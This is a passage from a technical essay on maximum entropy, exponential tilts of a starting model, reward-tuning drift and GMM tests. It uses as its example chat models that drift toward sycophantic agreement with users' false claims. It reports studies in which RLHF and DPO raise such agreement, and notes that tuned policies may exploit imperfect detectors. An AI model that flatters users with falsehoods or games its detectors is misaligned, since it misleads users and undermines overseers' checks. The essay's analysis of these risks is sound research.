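Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether anyone should use the rule, and they warn that worst-case reasoning has problems of its own. They also show that each way of scoring forecasts has its own version of entropy, and that the safest choice changes with the scoring. If the forecaster has to name the kind of reply that comes next, the safest strategy is to say "long" every time and toss a coin on agreement. That is right at least 35% of the time, while guesses drawn from p* are right 29% of the time. But a policy that always gave long replies wouldn't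 match the demonstrator's length statistics. A chat model can also do harm that these scores don't measure, because agreeing with a false claim misleads the user whatever the demonstrator would have done.

### Dividing up the possibilities

The 50% figure depends on counting one way to agree and one way to correct. If the engineers distinguish gentle corrections from blunt ones, there are three kinds of reply at each length, and the rule spreads probability evenly over them.

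| Ways to agree and to correct | Agreement, length matched | Agreement, long-and-agreeing share matched too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 18.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 33.3% | 13.5% |
| 1 and 19 | 5% | 5% |

The demonstrator is the same in every row. With 19 ways to correct, the rule gives exactly the right answer, but only someone who already knew the answer would have picked 19. Dividing replies as finely as possible, into strings of tokens, doesn't help either, because a uniform distribution over those strings produces gibberish.

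Defenders can reply that the division is information the user of the rule has to supply. In the physics of gases there is an accepted way to count states. Elsewhere, the user can choose a reference distribution r(y) and find the matching distribution with the smallest KL divergence from it, which is r(y) exp(Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(y)) / Z. Snoswell and colleagues rederive the 2008 method in this way, with the environment's own dynamics as the reference. The reply is sound, but the choice of division then becomes a choice of r. For language models the obvious candidate is the starting model, and its probabilities would then replace the coin toss.

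### An average is not the same as evidence

The maximum entropy rule requires expectations as input, but a demonstrator's finite record supplies only averages. If someone rolls a die once and gets a 6, the average is 6, and using it as the expectation gives a 6 probability 1 on every future roll. Porta Mana (2009) asked when it is appropriate to set expectations equal to observed averages, and compared the rule's answers with those of ordinary probability theory on fifteen dice problems.

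In the running example, a forecaster might consider every agreement rate equally plausible, separately for long and short replies. They would also expect 50% agreement, but with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. After ten long replies that all correct the user, their expected agreement rate in long replies would drop to one in twelve, or about 8%. A single distribution, such as the maximum entropy one, can be the same for a demonstrator who agrees at random and for one whose habits we don't know. The maximum entropy distribution stays at 50% if we treat each reply as an independent draw from it. If we instead add the ten replies as a new matched average, it goes to 0%, which is far too confident.

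*The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) addresses this gap for Jaynes's die with an average of 4.5. It presents two alternative solutions, both with error bars, which Jaynes's solution lacks. One still uses maximum entropy, but at a different level of description, and the other uses Bayesian updating.

The two approaches can also give different central estimates. For example, suppose a die has faces 1, 2 and 3 and a true average of 2.5. If every set of probabilities with that average is equally plausible, the expected probabilities are 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%. A commenter on the forum post *Putting in the Numbers* noted that these can't be the maximum entropy probabilities, which always form a geometric sequence. The maximum entropy probabilities are about 12%, 27% and 62%, so the difference is small in this case.

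Caticha (2012) defends entropy methods in *Entropic Inference and the Foundations of Physics* but accepts much of this. Caticha warns that sample averages are not expected values and that the rule cannot supply missing information. A large sample mostly solves the first problem, because its average is close to the expected value, but it doesn't supply the missing information. If we recorded only the lengths of a million more replies, the rule would still put agreement at 50%.

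### Wolf's dice

A maximum entropy prediction can be useful even when it is wrong. In the mid-nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded every result. Jaynes later used the records as a test case, and the forum post *Wolf's Dice* reproduces them. The table covers the white die. The misfit in the last row is chi-squared, the sum over the faces of (count − prediction)² / prediction. For a fair die it would average about 5.

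| Face | Wolf's count | Nothing matched | Average matched | Average and 3–4 share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,059 | 3,287 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,164 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 3,272 | 2,823 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 3,384 | 2,915 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,500 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,620 | 3,852 |
| Misfit | | 271 | 199 | 9.4 |

If no statistics are matched, the maximum entropy rule predicts a fair die, which fits the actual rolls very poorly. Matching the average roll, 3.598, doesn't help much, because 3 and 4 both came up far less often than predicted.

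Jaynes looked for physical causes. A die-maker can easily make two of the die's dimensions equal, but will find it harder to match the third. If the die is slightly too long between its 3 and 4 faces, it lands on those faces less often. The hollowed-out pips explain the high average, since the 6 face loses more material than the 1 face opposite and so tends to end up on top. Matching one statistic for each defect reduces the misfit to 9.4.

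Whether a chi-squared of 9.4 leaves anything to explain depends on the number of degrees of freedom. Fitting two multipliers to six faces leaves three, and chance alone would then produce so large a misfit about 2% of the time. With five, the figure is 9%. Jaynes first argued for five, but later admitted that this "hastily concocted" argument bothered him. While rechecking the numbers, he noticed that N times the entropy gap was half of chi-squared in every case, which ties the misfit to the counting argument above. The remaining errors also follow a pattern, with faces 2, 3 and 6, which meet at one corner, all coming up more often than predicted and the other three less often.

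A Bayesian comparison supports the physical explanation. The probability of the data is about 10⁻⁷⁰ for a fair die and 10⁻²⁰ for a die with six unknown probabilities. It is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a die with one axis unlike the other two and a difference between faces 1 and 6. That is thousands of times higher than for the more flexible model with six unknown probabilities.

The same reasoning applies to the chat model. The rule predicts 50% agreement and the demonstrator agrees 5% of the time, so the list of features is missing something that matters to the demonstrator. Formal tests can be used to check whether such a gap is larger than chance would produce. But Jaynes could see the gap in the dice data only because he had all six counts. If Wolf had kept only the average, the rule would have matched it perfectly, and nobody would have learned about the 3 and the 4. Engineers who never count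 agreeing replies would likewise miss the gap between 50% and 5%.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for missing constraints. Its algorithm fits a maximum entropy model to demonstrations, then looks for places that no demonstrator visited. If forbidding such a place makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable, the algorithm marks it as off limits. Shah and colleagues tested this on a small grid with ten trajectories from a simulated walker that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks, neither of which could enter water. The algorithm correctly marked the water, but it also marked several ordinary squares that neither walker had any reason to cross.

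## What does a pretrained starting model choose for them?

Developers start tuning a chat model from a pretrained model rather than from a uniform distribution over strings of tokens. The pretrained model already produces fluent text and has its own tendencies, including agreeing with some share of false claims. If training changes the model only as much as matching the statistics requires, those tendencies determine the behavior that the statistics don't constrain.

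### The nearest policy with the right averages

Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of reply y. Among all the policies with the demonstrator's averages, we look for the p with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, D(p‖π₀). Lagrange's method gives the same exponential form as before, with π₀ as the reference distribution:

p*(y) = π₀(y) exp(Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(y)) / Z

Statisticians call this an *exponential tilt* of π₀. It multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that depends only on the reply's matched features. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied the method to language models and noted that when π₀ is uniform, the result is Jaynes's rule. Imitation learning already had a counterpart, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a baseline policy. Snoswell and colleagues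 show that it is equivalent to the maximum entropy method if the baseline is uniform and all trajectories have the same length. The feature matching of Jelassi and colleagues would also produce a tilt of its base model if it included a KL penalty, which their experiments left out.

If two replies y and y′ have the same matched features, their factors are equal and cancel:

p*(y) / p*(y′) = π₀(y) / π₀(y′)

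So matching changes how often the model produces each group of replies with the same features, but not the relative probabilities of the replies within a group. The table shows the result for the running example.

| Kind of reply | Demonstrator | Starting model | Length matched | Long-and-agreeing share matched too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, agrees | 3.5% | 12% | 21% | 3.5% |
| Long, corrects | 66.5% | 28% | 49% | 66.5% |
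| Short, agrees | 1.5% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Short, corrects | 28.5% | 54% | 27% | 27% |
| All long replies | 70% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| All agreeing replies | 5% | 18% | 24% | 6.5% |

The engineers asked only for longer replies. To raise the share of long replies from 40% to 70%, the tilt multiplies the probability of every long reply by 1.75 and halves that of every short one. Long replies still agree with the user 30% of the time and short ones 10% of the time. But there are now more long replies, so overall agreement rises from 18% to 24%, further from the demonstrator's 5%.

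Matching the share of replies that are both long and agreeing lowers the overall agreement rate to 6.5%. The remaining error is all in the short replies, which still agree 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the demonstrator's short replies.

Both results are much closer to the demonstrator than the 50% and 18.5% that a uniform start gives. This is the main argument for staying near a pretrained model, but its strength depends on how closely that model's behavior already matches the demonstrator's. If the starting model had agreed in 60% of its long replies, matching length alone would have produced 45% agreement, even with the same demonstrator and statistics.

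There is a general sense in which matching helps. For any policy c in the feasible set,

D(c‖π₀) = D(c‖p*) + D(p*‖π₀)

Khalifa and colleagues call this the Pythagorean identity. It holds because subtracting D(c‖p*) from D(c‖π₀) leaves the average under c of ln [p*(y)/π₀(y)], which equals Σᵢ λᵢmᵢ − ln Z. This depends only on the matched averages, so it is the same for every feasible c, including p* itself, where it equals D(p*‖π₀). Therefore no other feasible policy is as close to π₀ as p*.

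The demonstrator is also in the feasible set, so the identity applies to its divergence from the model. That divergence starts at 0.33, falls to 0.15 once length matches, and to 0.005 once both statistics match. Matching length therefore brings the policy as a whole closer to the demonstrator, even though agreement moves further away. An engineer who checked only how well the model predicts the demonstrator's replies would see a clear improvement.

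### Drift as a regression slope

We can predict the rise in agreement without solving for the tilt. Suppose the engineers match one feature f, and slowly raise its multiplier λ from zero. Differentiating the tilt formula gives the initial rates at which the averages of f and of some unmatched behaviour g change:

rate for g = Cov(g, f), rate for f = Var(f)

Both are computed over the starting model's replies. Dividing one by the other gives

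change in g's average ≈ [Cov(g, f) / Var(f)] × change in f's average

The ratio in brackets is the slope of an ordinary regression of g on f. With several matched features, it becomes the coefficients of a multiple regression, and the predicted change in g is the sum of each coefficient times the change in its feature.

In the running example, agreement is 30% in long replies and 10% in short ones, so the slope is 0.2. Raising the share of long replies by 30 percentage points should therefore raise agreement by 6 points, from 18% to 24%. Adding the second statistic, the share of replies that are both long and agreeing, gives coefficients of −0.1 on the share of long replies and 1 on the share that are both. The first share rises by 30 points and the second falls by 8.5, so the predicted change in agreement is −3 − 8.5 = −11.5 points, from 18% to 6.5%.

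These predictions are exact, although the rule is in general only a first approximation. The tilt preserves the average of g within each group of replies with the same matched features, so the rule is exact whenever those group averages are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Otherwise it can be off. Suppose a starting model writes replies of 100, 200 and 300 words equally often, and agrees in 10%, 10% and 40% of them respectively. The slope is 15 percentage points per 100 words, so by the rule, raising the mean length from 200 to 250 words would lift agreement from 20% to 27.5%. The tilt lifts it to 28.5%.

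The slope of agreement against length comes from the starting model, not from the demonstrator's own correlations. This demonstrator agrees equally rarely at both lengths, but matching its length still makes the model agree more. Length doesn't have to cause agreement for this to happen. The starting model may write long replies mostly to users who seem invested in a claim, and also defer to those users. Training on length then makes those replies, and everything in them, more likely.

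Drift can also happen to improve the policy. If the starting model agreed in 10% of long replies and 30% of short ones, matching length would lower agreement from 22% to 16%. An engineer who thinks to measure agreement can find out which case applies before training by comparing long and short replies sampled from the starting model.

### Drift under a learned reward

Preference tuning works from a reward model's score r(x, y) instead of a list of averages, and its usual objective is to maximise

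E[r] − (1/β) D(π‖π₀)

where β measures how hard the optimisation pushes. (Some papers use β for the size of the penalty, which is the reciprocal.) The best policy is again a tilt, π₀(y | x) exp(βr(x, y)) / Z, with the reward in the place of the weighted features.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to ask when tuning makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Write E₀ and Cov₀ for averages and covariances over the starting model's replies, and E_β for averages after tuning. By the tilt formula, E_β[g] is E₀[g·e^(βr)] divided by Z, and Z is E₀[e^(βr)]. Subtracting E₀[g] gives their first theorem:

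E_β[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, e^(βr)) / Z

This holds exactly for any bounded behaviour and any β. A behaviour becomes more common if the starting model's replies that show it tend to have larger values of e^(βr).

For a behaviour that a reply either has or lacks, such as agreement, the formula simplifies. Let p be the starting model's agreement rate, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(βr) over its agreeing and correcting replies. Then

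change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

To check this against the running example, suppose the reward is 1 for a long reply and 0 for a short one, and β is ln 3.5, or about 1.25. Two thirds of the agreeing replies are long, so m₁ is 2.67. About a third of the correcting replies are long, so m₀ is 1.85. Z is 2, so the change is 0.18 × 0.82 × 0.81 / 2, or 6 percentage points, as before.

A confident starting model drifts little because the factor p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1. Tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, which is 1.44 in this example. A model that starts at 50% agreement goes to 59%, one that starts at 18% goes to 24%, and one that starts at 1% goes to 1.4%. Shapira and colleagues write that if a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, tuning has almost nothing to amplify.

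That is true only if m₁/m₀ is moderate. Suppose a model agrees once in a thousand replies, and agreement always earns one point more than correction. Tuning raises the rate of agreement to 0.27% at β = 1 and to 96% at β = 10, because it multiplies the odds by eᵝ.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change is approximately β·Cov₀(g, r). Its direction then depends on whether the starting model's agreeing replies score higher on average than its correcting ones. At larger β, a small further increase in β still changes the behaviour in proportion to the covariance between g and r, but under the current policy rather than the starting model. A covariance measured before training can therefore become inaccurate as training changes the policy.

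A prediction based on average scores can even have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing replies all score 1, while correcting replies mostly score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If one correction in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0, corrections average 0.3. With a starting model that agrees 18% of the time, mild pressure (β = 0.5) raises agreement to 21%. Stronger pressure (β = 2) lowers it to 4%, because the exponential then gives most of the weight to the few corrections that score 3. The opposite reversal can happen when a few agreeing replies have extreme scores. Reward distributions for three sampled prompts were skewed to differing degrees, so average scores may mislead in practice too.

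Developers can also apply a reward model without any further training, by drawing N replies from the starting model and keeping the one that scores highest. This is *best-of-N* selection. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than y. If ties have probability zero,

change in g's average = N·Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

In best-of-N, only the ranking of the replies matters, and a larger N shifts more of the probability to the top-ranked ones. Suppose every long reply outscores every short one, and scores are otherwise unrelated to agreement. With N = 2, the selected reply is long 64% of the time and agrees 22.8% of the time. With N = 4, these rise to 87% and 27.4%, and agreement approaches 30% as N grows. The formula describes best-of-N exactly, whereas training may not reach the optimum described by the tilt.

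### Where a reward for agreement comes from

Optimisation can amplify a reward for agreement but doesn't create it. Shapira and colleagues trace the reward to *mixed pairs*, comparisons where one reply agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing reply in a mixed pair. If the formula fits people's choices imperfectly, agreeing replies still score higher on average as long as the average log-odds exceeds a bound that grows with the misfit.

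A majority of votes for agreement doesn't guarantee it a higher average score than correction, because log-odds give heavy weight to near-certain losses. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth, a gushing one, wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average log-odds is about −0.09, so correction scores higher on average.

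Raters may prefer agreement with a false claim because they find it kinder or because they share the misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared misconceptions is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, and that independent judges would therefore produce less sycophantic models. They didn't test this.

Evidence on how much raters reward agreement has since become more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected replies in three sets of human comparisons, grading how strongly each reply endorsed what the user had said. Ties were the most common result in all three. In HH-RLHF, which records crowdworkers' choices, the preferred reply was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap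 was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user's factual claim was correct. But on false moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. So raters don't always reward flattery, which is consistent with the theory because it applies to each prompt separately. Chatbot Arena's users judge answers to their own questions, so its larger gap is consistent with the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when a dataset is full of correct claims, raters may reward agreement for good reasons and the model may still learn a broader link between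 agreement and reward.

An audit of the comparisons can also miss the source of a behaviour. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a language model with openly documented training. A stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, made the model abandon correct answers under pressure more often, 32% of the time instead of 12%, although the data contained no overt example of this behaviour. The covariance formula can accommodate this result, since DPO optimises an implicit reward, which may correlate with giving way. But the data contained no mixed pairs of the relevant kind for an audit to count.

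### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions with known answers from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. One question asks whether muscle can turn into fat if a person stops exercising. In each prompt, the user either suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's previous answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate and correct any mistake. Public reward models then scored all 128.

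On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for three reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so the larger public models did no better.

In the same measurements, the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Whether tuning raises agreement overall therefore depends on the 30 to 40% figure, the size of the gaps, and how undecided the starting model is on each prompt.

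The second experiment tested whether the measured gap predicts the direction of drift. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap, then ran best-of-N selection on ordinary replies from a different model fine-tuned on instructions but not on preferences. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original on the full set.

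The result is less surprising than it may sound, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the replies. It does show that a gap measured on replies written to instructions carries over to replies that another model writes without them. The measurement is therefore useful for forecasting, but it doesn't establish that the gap arises because the reward model scores agreement itself more highly. Replies written under an instruction to be supportive may also be warmer, more assertive or of a different length, and the experiment didn't control for length or sentiment. As the running example illustrates, a reward for length alone could raise agreement.

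### Cancelling the drift

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Consider all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does, and choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary tuned policy. That policy is the result of tuning with a slightly different reward, which subtracts λ from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief:

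λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)}

Tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so this penalty divides them by the same factor. If tuning would have lowered agreement, the penalty is zero.

In the running example, where a long reply earns 1 point, deducting 0.29 points from each agreeing reply would return agreement to the starting model's rate of 18%, not the demonstrator's 5%. It would also reduce the share of long replies from 70% to 68.6%, because many agreeing replies are long. To keep long replies at 70% and agreement at 18%, engineers would have to fit the two multipliers together. This amounts to adding agreement to the matched features, with the starting model's rate as the target.

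The correction therefore works only for a behaviour that someone has already named and can detect. It needs a detector for agreement and a way to tell which prompts contain a false belief. Working out a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all such prompts, which guarantees that the behaviour does not increase on average. They warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

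Shapira and colleagues prove that the minimal correction changes the tuned policy as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence, but they trained no model with it, and nobody has yet tested it end to end. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It is still unknown whether the minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of tuning than cruder penalties do. The closest later evidence is discouraging. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that penalising individual examples during DPO training of OLMo 3 reduced sycophancy only by giving up some of what the training was supposed to teach.

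### How closely training follows the formula

All these results describe an ideal optimum. A real reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and a real policy is a neural network that uses the same parameters for every reply. An update that makes replies longer can also change the content of the long replies, which an exact tilt never does.

Khalifa and colleagues could measure part of the gap because they computed the tilt before training towards it. They drew samples from the starting model, weighted each by exp(Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ), and adjusted the multipliers until the weighted averages matched their targets. Then they trained a second model to reproduce the weighted distribution. The starting model was a biography-writing version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Women were the subject of 7.4% of its biographies. The target was 50%, and the trained model reached about 36%.

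In another run they set four targets at once. The shares of biographies about people in business and sport were supposed to fall to 10% each, and ended at 10.2% and 11.9%. The shares about scientists and artists were supposed to rise to 40% each, but reached only about 20% and 32%. Since training missed the averages it explicitly targeted, there is little reason to expect behaviours without targets to match the regression rule's predictions exactly.

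For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues also trained GPT-2 by ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, rewarding text that a classifier labelled very positive. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism appeared 4,418 times. An exact tilt would have kept equally rewarded sentences in the same proportions as in GPT-2, where that sentence made up far less than 44% of the positive text.

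## What can the generalized method of moments test, and what can it not see?

Economists also fit models by matching averages, using the *generalized method of moments* (GMM), and they have a formal test for whether the remaining mismatches are larger than chance would produce. Hansen (1982), in *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, developed GMM for theories which imply that certain averages are zero. For example, if people forecast prices rationally, their errors should be uncorrelated with anything they knew when forecasting, because otherwise they could have used that knowledge to forecast better. Matching a demonstrator has the same form, since the demonstrator's average minus the policy's average should be zero for every matched feature.

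### Hansen's estimator

Suppose a model has q unknown parameters, θ, and implies r conditions. Write ū(θ) for the list of r sample averages that should all be zero at the right θ. For a policy, each entry is the demonstrator's average of one feature minus the average that the policy with parameters θ produces. Hansen's estimator is the θ that minimises

Q(θ) = ū(θ)ᵀ W ū(θ)

W is the *weighting matrix*. If only its diagonal entries are non-zero, Q is a weighted sum of the squared mismatches.

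A sample can satisfy r equations in q unknowns exactly if r is no larger than q, but generally not if r is larger, which is why the method looks for a minimum, as Kremer, Zhu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Functional Generalized Empirical Likelihood Estimation for Conditional Moment Restrictions*. If r equals q, the choice of W doesn't affect the estimates, as Shi (2020) shows for linear models in *Generalized Method of Moments*. If r is larger, W affects how precise they are. Hansen proved that the most precise choice is W = S⁻¹, where S is the covariance matrix of the quantities being averaged. This gives the most weight to the averages that the data determine best. Because S is unknown, economists often estimate θ with any reasonable W, use the result to estimate S, and then minimise again.

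The method also needs *identification*, which means that only one θ satisfies the true conditions. *Underidentification?* (Arellano, Hansen and Sentana, 2011) describes two checks. One is the *order condition*, which requires at least as many conditions as parameters and is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose engineers want to fit two parameters, a policy's share of long replies and its agreement rate, by matching two statistics, the shares of long and short replies. The order condition holds, but the share of short replies is 100% minus the share of long ones, and neither depends on the agreement rate, so matching them can't determine that rate.

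The *rank condition* rules out such cases. It uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each condition with respect to each parameter. If the Jacobian has rank q, any small change in the parameters violates at least one condition, so no other nearby θ fits. Here the rows are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the rank is 1, but 2 is needed. Even full rank doesn't rule out a second solution far away.

### The J test

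When r exceeds q, minimising Q sets q combinations of the conditions to zero. The other r − q combinations should be close to zero if the model is right, but the estimation doesn't force them to be. Economists call these *overidentifying restrictions*, and Hansen's test of them uses the statistic

J = N ū(θ̂)ᵀ S⁻¹ ū(θ̂)

where N is the sample size and θ̂ is the most precise estimate. If some θ satisfies every condition, J follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with r − q degrees of freedom.

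In the running example, suppose the engineers can adjust only one thing, the multiplier on long replies in an exponential tilt of the starting model. If the tilted model writes long replies a fraction ℓ of the time, it agrees with the user 0.1 + 0.2ℓ of the time, because its long replies agree 30% of the time and its short ones 10%. The engineers try to match both the 70% of long replies and the 5% of agreement in 1,000 demonstrator replies. Length and agreement are uncorrelated in the demonstrator's writing, so S has only its diagonal entries, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475:

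J = 1,000 × [(0.7 − ℓ)²/0.21 + (0.05 − 0.1 − 0.2ℓ)²/0.0475]

The minimum is 646, at ℓ = 0.557. With two conditions and one parameter, the test has one degree of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The test therefore rejects the idea that adjusting length can reproduce both of the demonstrator's averages.

### A perfect fit tests nothing

A language model has far more parameters than the number of statistics anyone has matched. Some setting of the parameters will usually meet every condition exactly, so J is zero and no degrees of freedom remain. The policy that always agrees with false claims and the one that never does both pass a length check perfectly. Training can still miss its targets, as it did for Khalifa and colleagues, but a miss is evidence about the training and doesn't establish that no setting of the parameters would fit.

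A real test needs a *held-out statistic*, an average of the demonstrator's behaviour that the engineers didn't use in training. It acts as an overidentifying restriction because training didn't force the policy to match it.

Suppose the engineers have tuned the starting model to match length, which raised its agreement rate to 24%. They then draw 1,000 replies from the model and collect 1,000 new ones from the demonstrator, and the rates in these samples happen to equal the true ones. The test statistic for agreement is the squared difference divided by its variance:

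(0.24 − 0.05)² / (0.24 × 0.76/1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/1,000) = 0.0361 / 0.00023 ≈ 157

With one degree of freedom, this rules out chance. The same calculation for length gives zero, because both samples have 70% long replies.

The figure of 157 depends on the replies being independent. Hansen's version of S allows for correlation between observations, and a test on chat data should make a similar allowance. If each sample came from 100 conversations of ten replies, with a correlation of 0.3 between replies in the same conversation, the variances would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large. The statistic would then be about 42, which is still decisive.

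Whether the test detects less obvious drift depends on which statistic the engineers hold out. When they also match the share of replies that are both long and agreeing, the model's overall agreement rate is 6.5% and the test statistic is 2.1. Chance would produce a value at least that large about 15% of the time, so the model passes, even though its short replies agree with false claims twice as often as the demonstrator's. If the engineers compare only the 300 short replies in each sample, the statistic is 5.5, and chance would produce a value at least that large 2% of the time. The difference is harder to detect in the overall rate because that rate includes 700 long replies that already match.

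Adding held-out statistics to a joint test can make drift harder to detect. Suppose one behaviour has drifted by three standard errors. At the usual 5% level, a test of that behaviour alone detects the drift about 85% of the time, but a joint test of it and 19 behaviours that haven't drifted detects it only about 36% of the time, because the noise in the others raises the threshold. Engineers could instead let an adversary search for the feature with the largest gap, or use an automated audit to suggest candidates, but then they have to account for the search when judging significance.

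A held-out statistic also stops being held out once it influences training. If engineers train ten versions of a model and release the one whose agreement rate is closest to 5%, they have matched that statistic by selection, so it can no longer serve as an independent check.

### Estimating the curve of equally good fits

Arellano and colleagues adapt the J test into an *I test*, which helps find which parameter values fit when many do. They pick several values of one parameter and let the other parameters vary across them. They require the original conditions to hold at all of these points at once, and run a J test on this enlarged set of conditions. If the test doesn't reject, the data are consistent with a whole curve of solutions, and the original model is probably underidentified. When the conditions are linear in the parameters, two distinct solutions are enough, because every point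 on the line through them is also a solution.

Arellano and colleagues use the example of a model of investors with two unknowns, risk aversion and a discount factor, which measures how much people value later consumption relative to present consumption. The model's two conditions concern returns on stocks and on bonds. With 288 months of US household data, the best fit had a risk aversion of 53.26 and a discount factor of 0.395. They then imposed the conditions at five values of risk aversion between 50 and 55. The discount factor fell from 0.442 to 0.370 across this range, and the test didn't reject the resulting curve, with a statistic of 0.054 and a p-value of 86%. A second model, which allows for private information and inequality in consumption, fitted best at a much more plausible risk aversion of 5.33. The test didn't reject a curve for that model either, with risk aversion running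 from 5 to 6 and a statistic of 0.536.

These results are weaker evidence of underidentification than the large p-values make them appear. Underidentification is the null hypothesis, so the test may fail to reject it simply because the data are uninformative. Arellano and colleagues also warn that selecting the range from the same data changes the test's distribution.

In the running example we already know the curve, because matching length and the share of replies that are both long and agreeing leaves the rate of agreement in short replies free. An I test would correctly fail to reject underidentification, since the conditions hold equally well at every point on the curve. If the engineers added overall agreement as a third condition, only a 5% rate of agreement in short replies would satisfy all three, and a large enough sample would lead the test to reject. A whole language model fails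 the order condition so badly that no test is needed to show it is underidentified. The curve is more useful than the test, because engineers can follow it and measure which behaviours change.

A test for identification that relies only on the Jacobian can mislead when the model is wrong. Kleibergen and Zhan (2025) propose using the difference between the usual rank statistic and the J statistic. In their study of asset pricing, this test often failed to reject a lack of identification, while the usual rank test wrongly indicated that the models were identified.

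### Errors the J test cannot detect

So far the demonstrator's averages have been correct. In practice, a classifier might misread hedged agreement as correction, or the people who label replies might share a misconception. Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*, provide a way to calculate how much each such error would affect an estimate. If the conditions are off by a small amount b, the estimate moves by approximately Λb, where

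Λ = −(GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀW

and G is the Jacobian. For the policy with one adjustable parameter, and W = S⁻¹, the entries of Λ are 0.85 for length and 0.75 for agreement. So if the engineers overestimate the demonstrator's share of long replies by one percentage point, the fitted share rises by 0.85 points. If they overestimate agreement by one point, it rises by 0.75 points.

The same idea applies to free behaviours. When a tilt matches its targets exactly, W drops out, and the sensitivity of a free behaviour to a target is the regression slope from the previous section. That slope was 0.2 when we regressed agreement with false claims on reply length. If the demonstrator writes long replies 65% of the time but the engineers set the target at 70%, the model will agree with false claims one percentage point more often than it would with the correct target.

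If the engineers overestimate the demonstrator's share of long replies by five points and agreement by one point, the fitted share of long replies rises by the full five points, but J doesn't change. The policy can reproduce both errors exactly because its agreement rises by one point for every five-point rise in long replies. By contrast, overestimating long replies by one point while underestimating agreement by 1.13 points leaves the fitted share unchanged and affects only J.

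Sueishi (2022), in *A Misuse of Specification Tests*, proves a general version of this. After rescaling by S, we can split any small error in the conditions into two perpendicular parts. The first, which a change of parameters could have produced, biases the estimate, and the J test has no power against it. The J test detects only the second part, which doesn't bias the estimate. Hall showed this for GMM in 2005, and Sueishi extends it to other efficient estimators and a wide class of tests. If a test rejects when an estimate is biased, Sueishi calls the detection "merely coincidental".

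The theorem covers errors comparable in size to sampling noise. *Repairing Locally Misspecified GMM* (2026) notes that a larger sample doesn't make the J test more powerful against such errors, which shrink as the sample grows. A larger sample generally does help against errors of fixed size, but Sueishi points out that these can stay hidden at any sample size if some wrong θ satisfies every condition. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) describes the view that a J test's failure to reject only ever indicates a lack of power. That is a sensible default for chat models, since nobody believes that a tuned model reproduces its demonstrator exactly.

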